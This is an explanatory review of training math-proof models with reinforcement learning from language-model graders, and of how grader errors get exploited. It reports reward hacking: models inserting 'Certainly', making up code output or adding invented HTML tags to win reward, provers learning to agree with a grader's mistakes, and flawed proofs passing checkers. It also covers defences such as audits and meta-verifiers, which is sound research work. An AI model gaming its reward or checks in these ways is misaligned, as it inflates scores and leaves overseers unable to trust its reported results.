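The lenient grader's 31.6 percent pass rate for flawed proofs could arise in either way. If one recognizable kind of flawed proof makes up 31.6 percent of the flawed attempts and always passes, while every other flawed proof fails, the error rates and J are unchanged. But that kind earns a reward of 1, while correct proofs average 0.77. If 10 percent of attempts are correct, the flawed kind has an advantage of +0.64, compared with an average of +0.41 for correct proofs, so training reinforces the flaw more strongly.

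Strictness doesn't remove this problem. If the strict panel's false accepts were also of one kind that always passes, that kind would have an advantage of +0.97, and a correct proof only +0.16. The flawed proofs would have such a large advantage because the panel rejects many correct proofs, so few others pass. The flaw would appear in only about 15 percent of groups of 16 at first, so the prover might take longer to learn it. This concern is realistic because every judge in the NVIDIA audit gave full marks to a proof that a counterexample refutes.

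*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding each to a perfect checker. The models were trained on arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. But when the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain margin of the right one, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the models stopped improving.

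Other runs rewarded any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", one model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations and levelled off at 64.3 percent correct, compared with 85.6 percent under the perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would have given the outputs that contain the pattern. Common patterns tended to cause a plateau if this average was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative average usually disappeared before they had much effect.

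A proof grader could have both kinds of weakness. If it passed any proof with a neat list of lemmas, the prover might learn to write such lists alongside sound arguments and then stop improving. If it passed any proof that called the hard step "standard", the prover would have a reason to leave that step out.

### Why accuracy at the start is a poor guide

One of the arithmetic experiments shows that a checker with fewer errors at the start can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers close to the right one and restricted it to answers on one side of the right one. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the final result was worse, especially for the larger model. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checker taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

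*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a starker case from its task in which the checker reads only the last two of twelve digits. The researchers added a hint to each prompt that had the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it earned the full reward. They first trained a small model on examples of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were wrong but acceptable to the checker, and 40 percent were rejected. If the model reproduced that mixture, the checker accepted 43 percent of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, giving a J of 0.57, which is better than either NVIDIA grader's. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

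*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives two theoretical reasons for such a rise. First, training reinforces wrong answers more when they already earn much of the reward. Second, an update meant to favour correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more, because they share features with correct ones. In the paper's simplified choice problems, correctness kept rising when wrong answers made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start. It rose and then fell when they made up 30 percent, and fell throughout when they made up half.

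Grader errors that nobody planted can also grow during training. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a four-billion-parameter language model, the programming score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct work, but the smaller one accepted more wrong work. They trained with each judge only once and did not identify a particular exploit.

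But some systematic errors stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests too weak to catch certain wrong programs and found that the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in two of its model families. A gap in one problem's tests may be hard to exploit on other problems, whereas a phrase that gets a wrong proof past a grader can work on every problem.

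Systematic false rejects are usually less dangerous, because the prover can learn to avoid whatever causes them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, the other inserted repeated words that fooled the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if a grader rejected every correct proof in some field, such as combinatorial geometry, the prover could not avoid the error and would learn nothing useful in that field.

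### Learning only from rejections

If a grader's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances, training can treat them differently. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, lower the probability of rejected answers but never directly raise that of accepted ones. The method works as follows:

1. It counts the accepted answers in a group.
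2. It makes each rejected answer less likely, with a force proportional to the accepted share of the group.
3. It reduces this force once the answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model.

If the grader rejects the whole group, the force is zero, because the method has no sign of what the model should write instead.

Xu and colleagues tested this on programming, logic puzzles and olympiad problems. Programming tests and puzzle constraints never reject a correct answer, but on one programming benchmark about two thirds of the answers that passed were wrong. For the olympiad problems, the model looked for errors in its own solutions. About 96 percent of the four-billion-parameter model's rejections were right, but 46 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it caught only one wrong answer in eight.

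Which method does better depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. On a set of programming contests, the four-billion-parameter model solved 26.9 percent of problems with one attempt after negative-only training, compared with 37.2 percent after GRPO. With 512 attempts, it solved 67.0 percent at least once after negative-only training, compared with 48.5 percent after GRPO and 51.1 percent before training. Negative-only training preserved more variety in the model's attempts. On the olympiad problems, where the grader rejected few attempts, the two methods scored within a point of each other with 16 attempts.

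For proofs, negative-only training would suit a lenient grader better than a strict one. In the example where 10 percent of attempts are correct, 96 percent of the proofs the lenient grader rejects are flawed. For the strict panel the figure is 92 percent, hardly more than the 90 percent of all attempts that are flawed. The strict panel's useful information is in its few acceptances, which negative-only training does not directly reinforce.

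### What strictness costs on hard problems

The table applies the two NVIDIA graders' error rates to problems of different difficulty, with 16 independent attempts per problem. A group is empty if the grader accepts none of its attempts.

| Attempts that are correct | Lenient: accepted proofs that are correct | Lenient: empty groups | Strict: accepted proofs that are correct | Strict: empty groups |
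|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 26% | 79% |
| 10% | 21% | under 0.1% | 65% | 63% |
| 50% | 71% | under 0.1% | 94% | 19% |

On the hardest problems, the strict panel gives no reward to about four in five groups. Most of the proofs it accepts are still flawed, because correct proofs are rare and it rejects most of them. An even stricter grader would help only if it rejected a larger share of the flawed proofs that the panel accepts than of the correct ones.

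A training team can avoid many empty groups by choosing easier problems. Moshkov and colleagues kept problems that their starting model solved in one to three out of four attempts, as judged by another model. They also replaced groups whose advantages were all zero, so that each update had a full batch. Replacing groups keeps the updates informative but takes extra attempts, and it does not help the prover with problems on which the grader never accepts a proof.

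### Defensive proofs

A strict grader can also make proofs longer and harder to read. If it fails proofs for leaving out routine steps, the prover can get more reward by spelling out every calculation and proving well-known theorems. As with the switch to Chinese in the arithmetic experiment, this avoids false rejects without improving the mathematics. Each added step is also another that the grader could reject.

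The output of Qu and colleagues' prover grew noticeably longer during training with a strict marking-scheme prompt. This is not good evidence of defensive writing, because the output includes the model's reasoning as well as the proof, and models trained on final answers also tend to write more. Testing for defensive writing would require measuring the length of the finished proof separately and having experts judge how much of the added detail is necessary.

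The grader's instructions can be strict about gaps in the argument but not about style. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an olympiad proof grader whose instructions changed in this direction. The first revision instructed it to be conservative and to ignore unsupported claims. A later revision instructed it to accept terse citations of standard results and proofs that differ from the reference solution, but to fail proofs with fatal gaps. This later revision brought its marks closer to those given by people.

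### Tightening over time

As with partial credit, there is a reason to grade leniently at first and more strictly later. Once half of the attempts are correct, the strict panel leaves fewer than a fifth of groups empty and raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 71 to 94 percent. Random errors also matter more late in training. In Rad and colleagues' theory, even a small constant rate of false rejects slows the removal of the last wrong answers.

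The prover could learn an exploit during the lenient phase. In the arithmetic task, false accepts came to dominate within 50 steps. A later, stricter grader could reverse this only if it recognized the flaw and the prover still sometimes wrote correct proofs. It would be safer to grade known exploits, such as empty answers and claims of correctness, strictly from the start and tighten only the standard for minor gaps over time.

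Changing the threshold may make little difference to J. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a formal proof. Raising the threshold of their first check lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 97.4 to 93.7 percent. Their accuracy figures imply that false accepts fell from about 19 to 15 percent, so J stayed at about 0.79. They used the more lenient setting to train a prover, but only for proofs that Lean had not finished checking in time. After one pass through the training data, the prover solved 62.2 percent of a set of competition problems on its first attempt, compared with 62.4 percent when Lean supplied all the rewards. Lean's verdicts on the other proofs probably helped limit exploitation.

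Another option is to alternate between graders. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step and the faulty one on the rest. This largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step. The models usually kept the pattern that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct work. For proofs, the best available substitute for a perfect checker would be a stronger grader or a panel of graders, which could also have blind spots.

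### Auditing accepted proofs

No schedule can correct an error that nobody has noticed, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the grader's verdicts alone are not enough to detect one. If the grader gave the same verdicts, training would proceed identically and leave the same records whether all the accepted proofs were correct or some were flawed.

The paper's remedy is to audit a sample of accepted answers and use the results in training. Each update makes the audited wrong answers less likely but leaves out any part of this change that would slow the growth of overall acceptance, so probability moves from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. In the twelve-digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2 percent, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2 percent. But the audits were always right, and the theory assumes the grader never rejects a correct answer,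 which is far from true of a strict panel.

Strictness does make audits faster. In a batch of 1,024 proofs of which 10 percent are correct, the lenient grader would accept about 370 and the strict panel about 29. At three and a half minutes per proof, an expert would need almost 22 hours to check the lenient grader's acceptances but less than two hours to check the strict panel's. Even two hours per batch is too much for a whole training run, so experts could check only occasional batches, and a stronger model would have to check the rest.

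The audits can also focus on the proofs most likely to reveal a pattern. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, repairing the tests for 18 of 250 programming tasks removed about half of the rewards for wrong programs. A team training a prover could start with problems where acceptances have risen suddenly, and with phrases or proof formats that have become common among accepted proofs. It would still need to check some randomly chosen proofs, since a new exploit may not look unusual.

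## How did the graders hold up in published training runs?

The best-documented runs that trained a prover on a language model's marks are DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), QED-Nano (April 2026), SU-01 (May 2026) and NVIDIA's Nemotron prover (September 2026). None of the four teams reports that its prover collapsed into exploiting the grader, and in the three later runs scores rose under a grader that was not used for the reward. But no team had experts mark proofs from several stages of training. The highest scores also came from systems that, after training, searched for proofs and checked them at length.

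### Right marks for invented reasons

Shao and colleagues trained their own grader for DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts marked a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, without a reference solution or a problem-specific marking scheme. The grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's. A grader could therefore get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right mark, even if it justified that mark with faults the proof did not contain.

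To close the loophole, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the grader's analysis. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the stated faults exist and justify the mark. It learned this from analyses that experts had marked for quality. The grader's reward then became a product:

reward = correct format (0 or 1) × closeness to the expert's mark × quality of the analysis

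With this reward, the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the quality term of the reward, so the grader may have partly learned to satisfy the meta-verifier. The team gives no expert scores that would rule this out.

Kong and colleagues used the same idea when they trained their university-level grader, but gave the second model, GPT-OSS-120B, an expert's analysis to compare against. It agreed with human assessments of the graders' explanations 96.7 percent of the time. When it judged proofs from the same collection by itself, it caught only 39 percent of the flawed ones. Checking a stated fault against an expert's analysis is evidently much easier than finding the fault. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no such analysis, so the 96.7 percent figure is weak evidence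 of its reliability.

A meta-verifier protects mainly against invented faults. If the grader overlooks a real fault, its analysis contains no claim about that fault for the meta-verifier to check.

### Retraining the grader on difficult proofs

As the prover improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the grader often missed on a single reading. Shao and colleagues used these proofs to retrain the grader, and automated the labelling:

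1. The grader analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark are valid, that mark becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

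Suppose two of eight analyses give a proof 0 and the other six give it 1. If the procedure requires two confirmed objections and the meta-verifier confirms both, the label is 0. If the meta-verifier rejects both, the label is 1. The procedure resembles a unanimity rule in which an objection counts only after a second check, so it should reject fewer correct proofs than plain unanimity.

This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no agreement rate. The main risk is in the fourth step, where a flawed proof gets a label of 1 if every analysis misses the flaw. That label then trains the next grader to accept the flaw. The prover also started each round as a copy of the newly trained grader, so the two may well have missed some of the same flaws.

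### A reward for honest self-assessment

The prover had a related fault. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found errors. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × grader's mark + 0.24 × agreement between the two marks × quality of the self-assessment

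Agreement is 1 minus the distance between the prover's own mark and the grader's. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table assumes the self-assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's mark for the proof | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the grader is right, a prover that admits its failed proof is wrong earns 0.24, and one that claims the proof is correct earns nothing. But if the grader wrongly scores a flawed proof 1, a prover that also scores it 1 can earn the full reward, while one that scores it 0 earns only 0.76. The formula rewards agreement with the grader, so training on it also teaches the prover to predict which errors the grader will miss.

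Moshkov and colleagues largely copied this design for the Nemotron prover but set the weight of the self-assessment to zero, so the reward depended only on the grader's mark for the proof. This removes both the incentive to agree with the grader's mistakes and the reward for admitting errors. They did not report a run with the self-assessment included, so its effect on exploitation remains unknown.

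### Scores before and after training on proof marks

The expert marks for DeepSeekMath-V2 cover only the finished system. Shao and colleagues also compared their prover's single attempts on 91 problems with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prover did best in every subject, but their own grader assigned the marks, so the comparison cannot show whether the prover exploited the grader.

QED-Nano provides a better test because different models graded the proofs in training and evaluation. GPT-OSS-20B was the training grader, and Qu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro for evaluation. Before reinforcement learning, the small prover learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows the stages separately and adds IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with final answers that a program can check. All figures are percentages.

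| Stage of QED-Nano | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With search added | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but left the IMO-ProofBench score almost unchanged. ProofBench's marking schemes follow the same procedure as those used in training, so the prover may partly have learned what such schemes reward. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the training schemes, so it is a less independent judge than it first appears. The ten-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the best evidence of real improvement because neither the training grader nor Gemini's marking schemes could inflate it, but it does not show that the proofs became more rigorous.

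Some of the gain may also come from the model learning to finish within the length limit. After the imitation stage, it often repeated itself until it reached the limit, and early in reinforcement learning about 60 percent of its attempts exceeded that limit.

In SU-01, Li and colleagues trained on final answers for 96 steps and then on proof grades for 104 steps. DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each solution 0 or 1 in the second stage, except for physics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both 30-problem halves of IMO-ProofBench.

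| Stage of SU-01 | Basic problems | Advanced problems | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.8 | 6.2 | 69.2 |
| After imitation | 57.6 | 14.8 | 59.8 |
| After training on final answers | 76.7 | 25.2 | 77.2 |
| After training on proof marks | 77.1 | 38.1 | 77.5 |
| With search added | 91.0 | 49.5 | – |

The proof stage raised scores only on the advanced problems, by 12.9 percentage points, or about four complete proofs. This is the clearest before-and-after result from any of the runs, and the evaluator and the training grader came from different companies. But the stage also introduced two other changes, so the new reward may not explain the whole gain.

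One change turned failed attempts into exercises in which the model had to find and repair the errors. The other change saved rare successes for reuse. If the grader accepted only one of eight attempts at a problem, that attempt could reappear in later training. Li and colleagues argue that such an attempt is safer to reuse than one that reached the right final answer by luck, because the grader has checked the whole argument.

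An accepted proof is also most likely to be flawed when it is the only success on a hard problem. Suppose that 2 percent of attempts are correct and that the grader passes 90 percent of correct proofs and 5 percent of flawed ones. Only about 27 percent of the accepted proofs are then correct, and replay would repeatedly reinforce the flawed ones. The method retires a problem once half of the new attempts succeed, but a spreading exploit would also meet that condition. Such errors evidently did not dominate training, since the independent scores rose, but Li and colleagues do not report how many of the saved proofs were valid.

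For the Nemotron prover, Moshkov and colleagues compared the training reward with GPT-5.5's marks on 133 proof problems, and both rose quickly. They also tested the model before and after reinforcement learning in a full search system, in which one model wrote, checked and revised the proofs. On 30 problems, the outside jury of three models gave the original version 162 of 210 points and the trained version 180.

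The trained version was also a stricter judge, so these totals reflect both better proof writing and better checking. It still accepted some of its own flawed proofs. A proof passed only if at least 60 readings returned a verdict and every verdict gave it full marks. The trained version accepted its proofs for 23 problems, but the jury gave them 152 of 161 possible points, so at least two fell short of full marks. The version fine-tuned on examples accepted proofs for 21 problems, and all 21 received full marks.

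*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to write and check proofs by imitating 816,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. None of its listed reinforcement-learning stages is specifically for proofs. When Li and colleagues tested it, it matched SU-01 on the basic problems (77.1 percent) but scored lower on the advanced ones (28.6 against 38.1 percent). This fits the idea that proof rewards help mainly on hard problems, although the two models differ in many other ways.

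### A contrasting run and the missing measurements

In one run on grade-school mathematics, the model in training clearly exploited its grader. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* replaced the usual answer check with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The grader's marks rose sharply, while true accuracy on the test set peaked early. The model in training had learned to get higher marks by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

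Penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point prevented the worst of this. Steering training towards solutions where small changes affect the reward less also did so, and gave better final accuracy. QED-Nano and SU-01 avoided a visible collapse without the penalty. Their graders were much stronger than the one in this experiment, which may have helped.

Gradual exploitation is harder to rule out. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked an exploitation rate, which can rise even while the reference panel's score is improving. None of the four teams published a comparable figure for proofs. Rising scores under Gemini or GPT-5.5 show that real improvement outweighed any losses, but some of the training reward could have come from grader errors.

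### What the human review of QED-Nano can exclude

Qu and colleagues checked for exploitation by having an experienced evaluator from their team review a sample of proofs and compare the marks with Gemini 3 Pro's. They found no clear evidence that the prover was exploiting Gemini, and reported only one large disagreement.

The published notes cover 14 problems and include two results for each, one from QED-Nano alone and one from a version with search. Out of 98 points, the evaluator gave QED-Nano 32 and the search version 55. On at least eight problems, the notes describe Gemini or its marking scheme as too generous, and never describe either as too harsh. Most of the differences are small, but errors that are all in the same direction could inflate a benchmark score.

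The large disagreement was on Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, where Gemini accepted the search version's proof and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof turns the geometry into a long algebraic calculation. It first uses D as the name of a point, then defines D as γ² + Δ², and later treats D² as equal to the same expression. It also contains a wrong formula and skips a lengthy simplification described as straightforward.

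Qu and colleagues do not consider this deliberate exploitation, because other models tried similar approaches. But exploitation requires no intent. If the grader tends to accept algebra that is too long to check, training could reinforce it, though one such proof does not show that training did so. Without search, QED-Nano's proof of the same problem had only minor errors and earned 6 points.

A more basic limitation of the review is that the prover's reward in training came from GPT-OSS-20B, not Gemini. A text that fooled GPT-OSS-20B but not Gemini would have received a low mark in the review. To find exploitation of GPT-OSS-20B, the evaluator would have to look at proofs that it marked highly, ideally from several stages of training.

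The sample is also small. If a tenth of the prover's proofs contained an exploit, a sample of 28 independent proofs would include none of them about 5 percent of the time, and a sample of 14 would include none 23 percent of the time. The realistic figure is somewhere in between, because the two versions often approached a problem in the same way, and it would be higher for a rarer exploit.

These figures are also accurate only if the evaluator recognizes every exploit, which is doubtful for long calculations. The evaluator gave one geometry proof full marks but noted that it had relied on Gemini's verdict because the proof was complex. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 team had the same difficulty with its model's solution to the IMO problem on which QED-Nano's evaluator had overruled Gemini. An olympiad gold medallist marked the other solutions, but the team had a model mark this one using a reference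 solution and a marking scheme. The 7 points it awarded brought the total to 35, the gold-medal threshold.

### How much of the headline scores came from search

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to experts who marked its best proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The marks are good evidence for the whole system, but they do not show how often the training grader accepted flawed proofs, because the experts saw only proofs chosen by a much stricter selection process.

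SU-01's results show the contribution of search more clearly. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 21 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO and 15 at the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both bronze-medal results. With search, it scored 35 on each, a gold-medal result. The search could restart up to ten times on a problem and accepted a proof only after it passed five checks in a row. The scores are not strictly comparable, because a model graded the single attempts, while three gold medallists graded the search results and the lowest of their marks counted.

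The medallists gave SU-01 no points for Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO because its argument depended on an invalid rearrangement of columns. In the audit of NVIDIA's panel, all three models also missed an error of this kind. QED-Nano, SU-01 and NVIDIA's fine-tuned model may share some weaknesses because they all learned from proofs written by DeepSeek models, though unrelated models can also make the same mistake.

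Search can also select proofs that fool a checker. On one inequality problem, the human evaluator gave 6 points to QED-Nano's single attempt and 0 to the search version's proof. That proof treated a well-known function as convex where it is not, and supported the claim by presenting the function's first derivative as its second.

The Nemotron system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, the only result here marked by official competition graders. The system combined all three versions of the model and started with 384 attempts per problem. It selected three of its four full-mark proofs from this first round without revising them. The entire run used about 2.3 billion tokens. Moshkov and colleagues do not report a score for the version trained on proof marks with one attempt per problem, so the medal does not measure how well that version's training grader held up.

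The table summarizes the runs. Unless otherwise noted, gains are in percentage points and come from the stage that used proof marks as rewards.

| Prover | Training grader and main defences | Gain under another grader | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Own three-level grader; second model checks stated faults; regular retraining | No before-and-after figure | 5 of 6 IMO 2025 problems solved, with search |
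| QED-Nano | GPT-OSS-20B; marking schemes and strict prompt | Gemini 3 Pro: +11.6 on ProofBench, +0.5 on IMO-ProofBench | One team member reviewed proofs of 14 problems; one large disagreement with Gemini |
| SU-01 | DeepSeekMath-V2, pass/fail; input filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: +12.9 on advanced problems, +0.4 on basic ones | 35 of 42 at IMO 2025, with search |
| Nemotron prover | Reward design from DeepSeekMath-V2, without self-assessment | Three-model jury: 162 to 180 of 210 points, with search in both cases | 30 of 42 at IMO 2026, with search and three model versions |
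| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | No listed stage with proof rewards; learned proofs by imitation | Not applicable | 35 of 42 at IMO 2025, including 7 points from a model grader |
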